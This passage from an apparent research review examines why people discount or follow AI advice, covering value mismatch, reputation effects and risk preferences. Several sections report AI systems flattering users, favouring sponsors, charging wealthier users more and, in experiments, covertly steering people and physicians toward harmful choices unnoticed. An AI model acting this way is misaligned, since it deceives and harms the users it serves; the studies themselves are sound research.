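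Discounting can also give a well-meaning advisor a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) proposes a model in which the judge takes the advice as an honest estimate and averages it with a prior belief, while the advisor picks whatever recommendation will bring the final decision to its target. If the judge starts at 20% in stocks, the target is 30%, and the advisor expects its advice to get a weight of 0.25, it will recommend 60%. Liu and Sinchaisri note that research on judges and advisors usually treats advisors as passive, and the advisors in the laboratory studies described earlier mostly were. If participants discounted their advice because they expected exaggeration, they were applying a habit from outside the experiment.

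### Machines tuned to please

A chatbot is more like the salesperson if its developers train it on users' approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) warns that users may rate a response highly because it agrees with them rather than because it is accurate.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, analyses an AI that knows more than the person it advises and aims both to be accurate and to increase that person's perceived welfare. This gives the AI an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who understand this can filter out the predictable political slant, but they still learn less because the AI's messages respond less to the facts. People who underestimate the incentive mistake the slant for information, so their political preferences distort their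 factual beliefs.

In the model, people who are already well informed get more informative and less slanted advice. The distortion does the most harm when someone's political preferences and prior beliefs conflict, and less when they coincide, which is the opposite of the usual worry about echo chambers. Greater sophistication can leave people worse off, because they interpret the messages better but the messages themselves get worse.

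If someone suspects that a machine's aims differ from their own, giving its advice little weight is sensible and doesn't mean they have misjudged its knowledge. But people don't seem to be very wary, which is a problem for this part of the view. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery, increases users' trust in an AI and their reliance on it. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an online experiment in which a chatbot that promoted the worse of two index funds reduced good choices by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was no less influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

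There may also be less to be wary of than the theory suggests. The language model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was measurably sycophantic, yet consulting it made people's decisions less polarised on average, and more accurate where a correct answer existed. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the depolarising effect. The useful information in the model's advice outweighed its sycophancy, at least outside the more personal and political questions where, according to the paper, flattery is likely to do more harm.

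### Competence and shared values in theories of trust

Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman argued in 1995 that trust in another party depends on its perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the relevant area. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond any selfish motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. The accuracy view concerns only ability, but a perfectly competent advisor can still deserve little trust, as the salesperson who earns commission does.

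Research on how the public responds to hazards such as nuclear power led to a related theory, *salient value similarity*, which the psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich developed in the 1990s. Most people cannot assess a regulator's technical work, so according to the theory they ask whether the regulator seems to share the values they think matter in the case at hand. These are the "salient" values, and the others need not match. A patient and a hospital's software might share only a strong preference for avoiding needless surgery, and in a decision about surgery that could be enough.

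*A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) turns the same idea into a rule for software agents choosing which other agents to rely on. Trust is a weighted sum of the other agent's past reliability and what is known about it, chiefly its values. The simplest version of the second part counts the relevant values the two agents share and subtracts the number on which they conflict. The model includes values because a track record is of little help in an unfamiliar situation. That seems right for people too, and it suggests that perceived values should matter most when someone first uses a machine or gives it a new kind of task. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* behaved roughly this way. When they moved from reading advice to choosing advisors for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the advisors that had recommended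 decisions in line with their values.

A weighted sum probably doesn't fit the worst cases, though. It implies that more competence always increases trust, but an advisor working against the judge becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

### What the view predicts

The clearest way to tell the two views apart is to ask the judge for a forecast as well as a decision. If judges discount the advice because they doubt its accuracy, both should barely change. If they discount it because they think the machine's values differ from theirs, their forecast should move from 4% to 6%, but the share they put in stocks should stop at 30%.

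The views also imply different remedies. Convincing the judge that the machine forecasts very well can raise the weight in the example to at most 0.18. Changing the machine's γ from 2 to 5 raises the weight to 1 without improving the forecast. On the accuracy view, changing γ should make no difference unless people take it as a sign of competence.

A third prediction is that cautious advice from a machine with a reputation for boldness should get more weight than bold advice from the same machine, at the same distance from the judge's first answer. Suppose the bold advisor, with its γ of 2, recommends only 15% in stocks. Its forecast must be just 1.2%, and a judge who adopts that forecast should go below the recommendation, to 6%. Real judges won't do this calculation, but they may well reason that things must be bad if even this program recommends so little stock. A general doubt about the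 machine's accuracy gives no reason to weight the two kinds of advice differently.

This doesn't explain why anyone would discount a machine more than a person, since a human advisor with a γ of 2 poses the same problem for the cautious judge. For a value mismatch to produce algorithm aversion, people must believe that a machine's priorities differ from their own more than a human advisor's do, and some evidence suggests they don't. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studied repeated advice from experts who might be biased. People distrusted experts who stuck to their advice because they seemed biased, and experts who revised it because they seemed to know too little. Compliance recovered substantially when the advisor was an algorithm. This is evidence against the idea that people suspect machines of ulterior motives, although someone could believe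 a program has no such motives and still think it too willing to take risks.

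## The view that people object to the source or fear the blame

An employee can believe that a machine forecasts better than they do, want what it was built to deliver, and still overrule it because they fear their boss will blame them for following it. Someone else may simply dislike taking advice from software. Neither doubts the machine's accuracy or priorities, so better forecasts or better-matched aims might not change what they do. Fear of blame can also lead people to follow advice they privately think is wrong.

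### Overriding the machine to look skilled

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models an employee who has to predict which of two equally likely outcomes will happen. The employee has a hunch and also sees an algorithm's prediction. Half the employees are high-skilled, with hunches more accurate than the algorithm, and half are low-skilled, with less accurate hunches. Employees know which kind they are, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the employee's forecast and eventually the outcome, and uses them to work out how likely the employee is to be high-skilled. The employee cares only about looking high-skilled.

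In Weitzner's numerical example, low-skilled employees' hunches are right 55% of the time, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, and high-skilled employees' hunches are right 62% of the time. Before the company has an algorithm, the manager can judge employees only by whether their forecasts come true, so every employee does best by reporting their hunch honestly.

Now the company introduces the algorithm. Ideally, low-skilled employees would copy it and high-skilled employees would ignore it, which would make 61% of forecasts correct. But then only skilled employees would override the algorithm, so the manager would take any override as proof of skill, even if the forecast turned out wrong. If an employee agreed with the algorithm, the manager would put the chance that they were skilled at only 38% after a correct forecast and 28% after a wrong one. Every low-skilled employee would therefore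 want to override the algorithm too, so the ideal arrangement would not last.

As more low-skilled employees override the algorithm, an override impresses the manager less. The override rate settles when a low-skilled employee who disagrees with the algorithm looks equally good whether they override it or follow it. With these numbers, that happens only when low-skilled employees override the algorithm in 98.5% of the cases where they disagree with it. Forecasts are then right 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the algorithm alone and almost the same as the employees without it.

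The example is extreme because the best employees barely beat the algorithm. If low-skilled employees are 55% accurate, the algorithm 70% and skilled employees 90%, Weitzner's equations imply that low-skilled employees override the algorithm about 65% of the time when they disagree with it. About 75% of forecasts are correct, which is better than the algorithm's 70% but worse than the 80% that efficient use would give. Overriding also becomes more common as the algorithm gets less accurate, because it reduces accuracy less and is better evidence of skill, since skilled employees disagree with the algorithm more often.

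Weitzner cites a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues, in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, as evidence that relying on a machine can look bad. But the model does not require the advisor to be a machine. A forecast from an outside consultant would create the same incentive if the manager could see it. The model can explain aversion to machines in particular only if people think that relying on software makes them look worse than relying on a person does. The participants in Yaniv's and Dietvorst's experiments also had no manager to impress, so the model explains little of the laboratory evidence, though it may still apply to workplaces.

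Concern for reputation also complicates the test for a value mismatch, which asks judges for both a forecast and a decision. An employee protecting their reputation might privately accept the machine's forecast but publicly decide against it. An investor who accepts the forecast but wants to take more or less risk than the machine's advice assumes would show the same pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would also have to vary whether anyone else sees the decision.

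### Following the machine to stay out of trouble

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, start from a different worry, that going against a recommendation and being wrong is worse than just being wrong. Consider a doctor who must decide whether to order a test. Suppose an unneeded test costs 1 and a missed disease costs 4. The doctor should skip the test only if the chance of disease is no higher than

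cost of an unneeded test ÷ (cost of an unneeded test + cost of a missed disease)

which is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal cost for mistakes that go against the machine. Say the doctor suffers an extra 5 for missing a disease after the machine recommended a test, and an extra 1 for ordering an unneeded test after it recommended none.

| Machine's recommendation | Cost to the doctor of an unneeded test | Cost to the doctor of a missed disease | Doctor skips the test if the risk is at most |
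|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Test | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Don't test | 2 | 4 | 33% |

The risk in the last column is the doctor's estimate after taking the recommendation into account, so the shift in the threshold comes on top of the change the advice has already made to the doctor's beliefs. Suppose the machine recommends a test, and the doctor, knowing this and having examined the patient, puts the risk at 15%. The expected loss is 0.85 from testing and 0.60 from skipping, so skipping is better. But the personal loss raises the doctor's own expected loss from skipping to 1.35, so the doctor orders the test.

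The recommendation leads the doctor to act as if a missed disease were nine times as bad as an unneeded test, instead of four times. A researcher who inferred the doctor's values from these decisions would greatly overestimate the doctor's caution.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect people to be reluctant to depart from a machine's recommendation. One is institutional, since departing from it may trigger an audit or a backlash. The other comes from research on loss aversion, the tendency for losses to weigh more than equal gains. If people treat the recommended action as their starting point, a bad result from departing from it feels like a loss. In both cases, people follow the machine too much and fail to use what only they know, such as something a patient mentioned in the consulting room.

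Better design can reduce the damage but not remove it. If doctors are afraid to defy a recommendation to test, the machine should recommend tests less often. It can also give no recommendation when its confidence is low, so the doctor has none to defy. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this can improve decisions even though it withholds useful information.

Weitzner's mechanism therefore lowers reliance, while McLaughlin and Spiess's raises it, and the same workplace could have both. Hiding the machine's recommendation from the manager but not from the employee would help to tell them apart. The employees Weitzner describes would follow the machine more, because they could no longer prove anything to the manager by overriding it. Employees who feared an audit would follow it less. Those who were merely loss averse would behave as before, since they could still see the recommendation. Weitzner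 considers hiding the recommendation from the manager as a remedy but doubts it is practical, because the people who maintain the algorithm will want to see its output.

Defying a machine may be uncomfortable even when nobody is checking. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on a 440-person experiment in which computer recommendations conflicted with people's own judgements. People were less confident when the advice supposedly came from AI, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. This is consistent with discomfort at going against the machine, but there is a more ordinary explanation. Someone who learns that a competent advisor disagrees, and sticks with their answer anyway, has good reason to be less sure of it.

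### Betrayal by a person and by a program

Objections to the source don't always count against machines. Many people would rather lose money to bad luck than lose the same amount to someone they trusted, a preference economists call *betrayal aversion*. They might accept a 10% chance that an investment fails but refuse a 10% chance that their advisor cheats them.

*Till Tech Do Us Part* tested for betrayal aversion in an experimental financial market where the risk of betrayal was the same whether the advisor was human or algorithmic. Betrayal aversion made people significantly less willing to delegate to the human expert, and refusing the human's advice cut their later earnings by 20%. The experiment found no betrayal aversion and no loss of earnings with the algorithmic expert.

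Betrayal aversion therefore gives machines an advantage over human advisors, at least for delegation in financial markets. It can explain why someone would prefer an algorithm without thinking it more accurate or more honest, but it can't explain algorithm aversion. It also makes experiments that compare human and machine advice harder to interpret, because a small difference might mean that people don't mind machines, or that they dislike machines about as much as they fear betrayal by humans.

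### Separating dislike from doubts about ability

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, tries to isolate plain dislike by adapting an economic model that other researchers had built to study gender discrimination. In the model, someone evaluates a piece of work and knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it. The difference in how favourably they judge the two is

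aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

The weight w measures how much the evaluator relies on prior beliefs about the source rather than on the work. It is 0.5 if the two are equally informative, 0.1 if the work is nine times as informative, and zero if the evaluator can check the work perfectly. At zero, doubts about the source's ability no longer matter, but dislike of the source still counts in full. So an aversion that fades as the work becomes easier to check comes from beliefs about the source, and one that stays the same comes from dislike.

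Antoniou tested this in March 2025 with 349 people in the UK, who judged whether each of five answers to economics questions was correct. One group got objective questions with mathematical answers. The other got subjective questions that called for judgement, such as whether a rent freeze would ease a housing crisis. Within each group, some people were told that the answers came from economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and some were told nothing about the source. The answers were the same whatever the source, with three right and two wrong. Participants earned £0.50 for each correct judgement, so rejecting a right answer out of dislike for its source would have cost them money.

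The score was the number of answers a person accepted minus the number they rejected, and could range from −5 to 5. Answers labelled as human scored 0.26 higher than those labelled as AI on the subjective questions and 0.12 lower on the objective questions. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.418 and p = 0.746), nor was the difference between them (p = 0.440). Participants weren't simply ignoring the labels, because on the objective questions, naming either source raised the score by more than a point compared with naming none.

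This is evidence against a strong dislike of algorithms, but the experiment could easily have missed a weak one. Antoniou puts the chance of detecting a small to moderate effect at only about 52%. The result for subjective questions is compatible with anything from a slight preference for AI to a human advantage of about 0.9 points. The objective questions were also apparently harder than the subjective ones, although Antoniou had expected them to be easier to check. Participants judged 1.18 more answers correctly on the subjective questions.

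Dislike of a machine may also have little effect when people only judge whether an answer is correct, since a person can resent a chatbot and still recognise that it is right. Antoniou suggests that aversion may show up more in delegation, where people could regret having entrusted a decision to a machine. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary from the American Marketing Association, describes a meta-analysis that similarly distinguishes bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. A null result from people who were only marking answers therefore can't rule out aversion among people deciding whether to follow advice.

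### Whether dislike changes what people do

Investment experiments are closer to the situation that matters because participants have to act on the advice. Musso and Kappes (2023) asked people whether they preferred human or AI advisors, then gave them advice from one or the other in an investment game with real incentives. The first experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) reports that participants used AI and human advice to a similar degree, even if they preferred human advice. The psychological factors that predicted which advisor people preferred were different from those that predicted how they used the advice.

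Larger participant totals have since come from the same university, now called City St George's, University of London. *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt*, a German-language news report published by pressetext in November 2026, reports the main finding that an aversion to AI does not reduce its influence on people's decisions. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, puts the number of participants at 1,250. That figure may include the 716 people from the first two experiments, so this may not be a wholly separate confirmation.

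In the first two experiments, people with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred, so dislike may matter for this minority while barely changing the average. The participants also received advice whether they wanted it or not. Outside the laboratory, someone who dislikes AI may never ask it for advice, and an experiment that gives everyone advice would not detect this.

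The index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues is also evidence against the view that people simply dislike machine advice. Participants followed a chatbot's promotion of one of the two funds significantly more than advice from people who had a financial incentive to promote it. Any general dislike they had of machine advice was too weak to offset whatever made the chatbot persuasive.

People don't necessarily follow a machine they like, either. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT or another participant, while others decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisors. Participants rated the AI advisor as much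 more trustworthy than the human one, by 0.92 standard deviations, and its advice as more convincing and of higher quality. Yet donations did not differ statistically significantly between the groups, averaging £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice.

The result is weaker evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour than it appears, because the AI and human advisors recommended nearly the same thing. Among advisors who named an amount, the average was £36.7 for AI and £35.9 for humans, so participants who trusted the AI more had little reason to donate a different amount. The AI also endorsed what the participant already wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged it. Participants who fully accepted such an endorsement would donate what they had already planned to.

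## What people assume about a machine's values, and whether they notice a mismatch

On the value-mismatch view, a judge discounts advice because of a belief about the machine's priorities. An investor who thinks a program takes too much risk, for example, must have some idea, however vague, of its risk aversion, γ. Researchers have mostly studied such beliefs about moral decisions, where people fairly consistently expect a machine to add up the consequences and recommend the option with the best total.

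### Machines as maximisers

Philosophers call this way of judging acts utilitarian. A utilitarian surgeon would take the organs of one comatose patient to save five others if the total benefit was greater. Someone who believes doctors must never kill a patient would refuse.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. The studies compared human advisors with "artificial moral advisors", AI systems designed to help people make ethical decisions. Participants trusted the humans more, even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisors, whether human or AI, less than others, and they expected the AI to be more utilitarian than the human.

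*People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary from Everett's university, the University of Kent, describes two kinds of utilitarian judgement that lowered trust. "Instrumental harm" means harming some people for the greater good, and "impartial beneficence" means putting a larger number of strangers ahead of people closer to home. A person can accept one and reject the other. For example, someone who gives most of their income to strangers abroad might still refuse to sacrifice the comatose patient.

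The finding that best supports the value-mismatch view is that even participants who agreed with the AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human. Since they didn't object to the decision itself, their expectation looks like a belief about how the machine ranks outcomes. An accuracy theorist could reply that they thought the AI had been lucky and would misunderstand the next situation. Either way, Myers and Everett measured trust and expectations, so their studies show that people hold the belief but not how much less weight they give the advice because of it.

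*Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) reported a similar belief before chatbots were in wide use. People thought algorithms were more likely than human decision-makers to maximise some measured outcome. They objected to this strategy when a decision involved a moral trade-off, so they disapproved of algorithms making such decisions. The objection is to the decision rule, not the forecasts, so a person could believe that a hospital's software predicts survival perfectly and still object if it allocates beds purely by expected years of life.

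Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people have many moral rules, that these often conflict, and that their order of priority depends on the context. Decisions range from choosing a driving route, which raises few moral questions, to deciding which patients to treat first, which raises many, and a large number fall somewhere in between. For clearly moral decisions, Dietvorst suggests that organisations consider using the algorithm's predictions but giving a human the final say, which would let a person decide which moral rules take priority.

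People's beliefs about a machine's values are linked to their beliefs about its ability. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people who read about a more intelligent AI also expected it to be more moral. An experimenter who praises a machine's competence, hoping to change only how accurate people think it is, may therefore also reduce the mismatch they see between its values and their own.

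People also revise their expectations fairly easily. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a test with GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants at first preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas, and in 47% once its high quality was evident. When they were not told the source, they preferred it in 53.7%. Evident quality thus closed about three quarters of the gap between the first and last figures. Participants may have found the AI more competent than they had thought, or its values more like theirs, but these two explanations are hard to separate in ethics.

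People do not always hold utilitarian advice against a machine. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people facing severe dilemmas credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one, particularly when it recommended the utilitarian option. However, people may credit a chatbot with moral agency without following its advice.

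### Robot and human advisors in a war dilemma

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take less moral advice from a machine than from a human. For three months, 62 US military cadets did command-and-control exercises, 41 with a humanoid robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, killing about 6 million people, to saving all the soldiers and sacrificing all the civilians, killing about 4 million.

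After choosing, the cadets read their assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths and chose again. They then read the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, and chose a third time.

The first recommendation changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48%). The robot was as influential as the human even though it recommended sacrificing all the civilians because the total was lower, which is close to what people say they distrust in machines. But with groups this small, the true difference could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction. The cadets had also known their robot for three months, and that experience may have replaced their first assumptions about it.

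If the cadets had thought of the robot as a natural utilitarian, its later argument for the civilians should have been more persuasive, because they would not have expected it. Of those who had changed their answer the first time, 18 of 20 changed it again on the robot's advice and all 10 did on the human's. These rates are too close to 100% to show any advantage for the robot. They suggest that many cadets had no settled view and followed whichever consideration they had read last. About half of those who changed their answer the first time later returned to their original one.

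### How utilitarian and how cautious the models are

The belief that AI is utilitarian was wrong about the two chatbots that Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) tested in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*. They gave 12 dilemmas to ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet, all of which earlier researchers had put to Iranian bilinguals. In one, a hospital director must decide whether to take their own son off a ventilator to save five other patients. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some dilemmas and rule-based answers to others, depending on the details.

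These models are old by late 2026, and 12 dilemmas is a small sample. Some of the dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, are so famous that a model may have learned a standard answer, which would be poor evidence of its advice on other questions. People's expectation may also be right about other kinds of machine, such as a program that ranks patients by a single score, which does maximise a measured outcome.

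Chatbots have mostly tested as cautious about risk, contrary to the theoretical worry that a system built to maximise the average payoff would be bolder than most of its users. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, tested 30 language models and found a range of attitudes that leaned towards caution. They then further trained Mistral 7B, a small model whose makers had done little to align it with human values, on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The model had mostly described itself as risk neutral, but after this training 98% of its answers were risk averse. It also put less money into a stock fund and more into US government bonds, and telling it to love risk did not easily reverse the change.

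One of their tests is weaker than it looks. They offered each model $10 to invest in a bet with equal chances of doubling the stake or losing it. The expected gain is zero, so a risk-neutral investor would be indifferent to the bet. Investing little shows that a model doesn't seek risk, but not how much expected gain it would give up for safety. The choice between stocks and bonds is better evidence, because stocks usually have the higher expected return.

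The same training affected Mistral's forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues had the model read companies' discussions of their earnings and score how much the companies would invest. In the version trained on all three qualities, the average score fell from 0.124 to 0.001, and the scores on their own no longer predicted actual investment. A user of such a model would have reason to doubt both its values and its accuracy, and both problems would come from the same training.

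*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared newer models with professional advisors. In late 2019 and early 2020, 190 financial advisors at private banks in Western Europe read descriptions of ten fictional clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each, from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). ChatGPT and Gemini later did the same task. The advisors' average choice was 3.68. The models' averages were between 0.19 and 1.15 steps safer, depending on the model and the prompt. Each step towards safety lowers the client's expected annual return by about one percentage point.

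Baeckström and Matkovskyy conclude that the models act as if they overestimate how much investors dislike risk. But the professionals are a questionable standard for what clients want. They held 41% of their own portfolios in equities, while their real clients held 28%. Professionals who held more equities themselves were also more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. A cautious client might find the chatbot's priorities closer to their own than the banker's.

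Someone who mistakes a cautious chatbot for a bold maximiser could make the same error as the judge who mistook a γ of 5 for a γ of 2, and sell stocks when the forecast was a reason to buy them.

It's unclear whether real investors make this mistake. The people Dietvorst and Bartels studied expected an algorithm to maximise something, but people can expect that without expecting it to be bold, because a program can maximise a measure that penalises losses.

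### Commercial aims

Some well-documented mismatches between chatbots and their users involve commercial interests more than moral philosophy. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when a company's interests conflict with the user's. Most of the models favored the company at the user's expense in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative 83% of the time, and GPT 5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored options 94% of the time.

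A mismatch can also arise without anyone requesting it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Mireshghallah (2026) ran 325,000 trials in which 13 AI agents chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for users whose emails or personal profiles they could read. Eight of the models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made identical requests. Larger and more capable models were no better, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect.

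Choosing a more expensive flight for a rich user could be a sensible guess about what that user wants. But some agents did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which is plainly a mismatch. The difference largely disappeared when the users' financial details were hidden. Hiding other details didn't remove it, and in the insurance trials made it up to 40% larger, because the agents inferred wealth from the remaining clues.

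Users would struggle to detect this themselves, because they see the flight the agent picked for them but not the one it would have picked for someone poorer.

### Advisors with a hidden aim

If people are generally suspicious of machines' aims, they should resist a machine that is working against them. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues tested this in *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, September 2026). Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the study in detail.

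The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, or emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three worse ones. The worse purchases included a product that did not exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI advisor for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

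One group of participants had a neutral advisor. A second group's advisor had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the person to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and nothing for the good one. A third group's advisor had the same hidden aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

The hidden aim multiplied the odds that participants would prefer the worse option by roughly five to eight. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reports this as choosing bad options five to eight times more often, but the same change is smaller when measured as frequency. If 20% of people preferred the worse option after neutral advice, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by five gives 5 to 4, or 56% of people, which is a little under three times as many. The share of participants who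 preferred the worse option rose by at most 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. Adding the manipulation tactics did not reliably make the advice more effective.

Between 76% and 87% of participants still called the advisors with a hidden aim helpful. For purchases, a noticeably higher share, 97.5%, called the neutral advisor helpful, so some people may have sensed that something was wrong with the others. For emotional problems, 87.2% called the neutral advisor helpful, almost the same as the 86.5% for one of the advisors working against the user. A few participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked.

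This result is some evidence against the view that people are generally suspicious of machines' aims. It is weaker evidence about real decisions, because the scenarios were hypothetical and participants only rated options. Calling an advisor helpful also isn't quite the same as believing that it wants what you want. A shopper might find a salesperson helpful while knowing about the commission. The experiment also cannot show whether people are less watchful with machines than with humans, because no participant talked to a human with the same hidden aim.

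Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from harmful machine advice. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians make diagnostic and treatment decisions in neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, one telling it to steer them towards the correct options and the other towards harmful ones. The harmful instructions raised the rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49% and cut correct decisions from 83% to 25%.

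Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something, but only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Most of those who saw a problem seem not to have attributed it to a difference in aims. They may have attributed it to ordinary error, which would be reasonable, since hallucination is a familiar fault of chatbots, unlike deliberate sabotage. If so, a real value mismatch can lead people to doubt a machine's accuracy rather than its values.

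An AI agent's influence can be harder to notice when neither option is wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices of method, and for the recommendation itself, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

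Accepting a defensible option isn't a mistake, and the specialists may have found the arguments good. But they did not know the agent had a leaning, so they had no reason to correct for it, much like the people in Egorov and Sonin's model who underestimate the AI's incentive to please.

### Perceived and actual mismatch

These findings are consistent with the claim that people discount advice when they think a machine's values differ from theirs, because most of the participants who followed a hostile advisor apparently perceived no difference. The experiments do refute the idea that people discount advice according to how much the machine's values actually differ from their own. Advisors with hostile aims influenced participants a great deal, while participants in the moral-advice studies trusted an AI less than a human who had given identical advice.

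Weight of advice is therefore poor evidence of whether a machine's values match the judge's. Researchers studying value mismatch have to vary the machine's aims separately from what people believe about them, and should ask participants whether they noticed a difference. Otherwise, a researcher who gives a machine different values and finds no change in reliance cannot tell whether people didn't mind the difference or didn't notice it.

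People also seem to be suspicious of machines in the wrong situations. They expect machines to be coldly calculating in moral dilemmas, but the chatbots that Barabadi and colleagues tested were not consistently utilitarian. They are much less wary when choosing a fitness tracker or, in an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a fund, although a commercial motive behind the advice is more likely there.

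People who notice something questionable about a machine's aims may not trust it less. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants rated the AI advisors as more sycophantic than the human ones, yet still trusted them more. An advisor that keeps agreeing with someone gives the impression of sharing their values, which could explain this result. Some people do look for more than agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants most often chose to consult an advisor that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision (40% of cases).

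## Whether a difference in risk preference lowers the weight given to advice

If people discount a machine's advice because they think its risk preference differs from theirs, a cautious investor should move less towards a bold program's recommendation than towards a cautious program's, even when the two forecast equally well. A bold investor should do the reverse. Experiments have found little sign of this pattern, but nobody seems to have run an experiment that would show it clearly.

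### Bold and cautious pension advice

The most direct evidence comes from *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, an August 2026 paper on 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of their past returns, risk grades and volatility (how much returns vary around their average). They then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could revise their own. A computer simulated how each final portfolio would grow until the participant turned 60, and the result determined a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (up to roughly $20), so both return and risk affected what people earned.

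The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the same product table and the same request for high returns with limited volatility. GPT-4 Turbo put 60% of the money into the five riskiest products, while GPT-4o put in 20%. The riskier portfolio therefore had higher volatility (9.6% versus 3.3%) and an expected return about 3 percentage points higher. Each participant saw one of the two portfolios, chosen at random. They knew that an AI had recommended it, but not which model or how good its past advice had been.

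Neither portfolio was clearly better. The Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, divides a portfolio's expected return above that of a safe product by its volatility. If the products' returns move independently, the ratio was 0.54 for the bold portfolio and 0.61 for the cautious one. If the returns are modestly correlated, the bold portfolio has the higher ratio.

Participants who saw the bold portfolio finished with 2.1 percentage points more volatility and 1.2 points more expected return than those who saw the cautious one. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their final portfolios' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, moving about halfway to the recommendation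 on average. Including those who changed nothing, the average weight of advice was 0.41, close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice in general.

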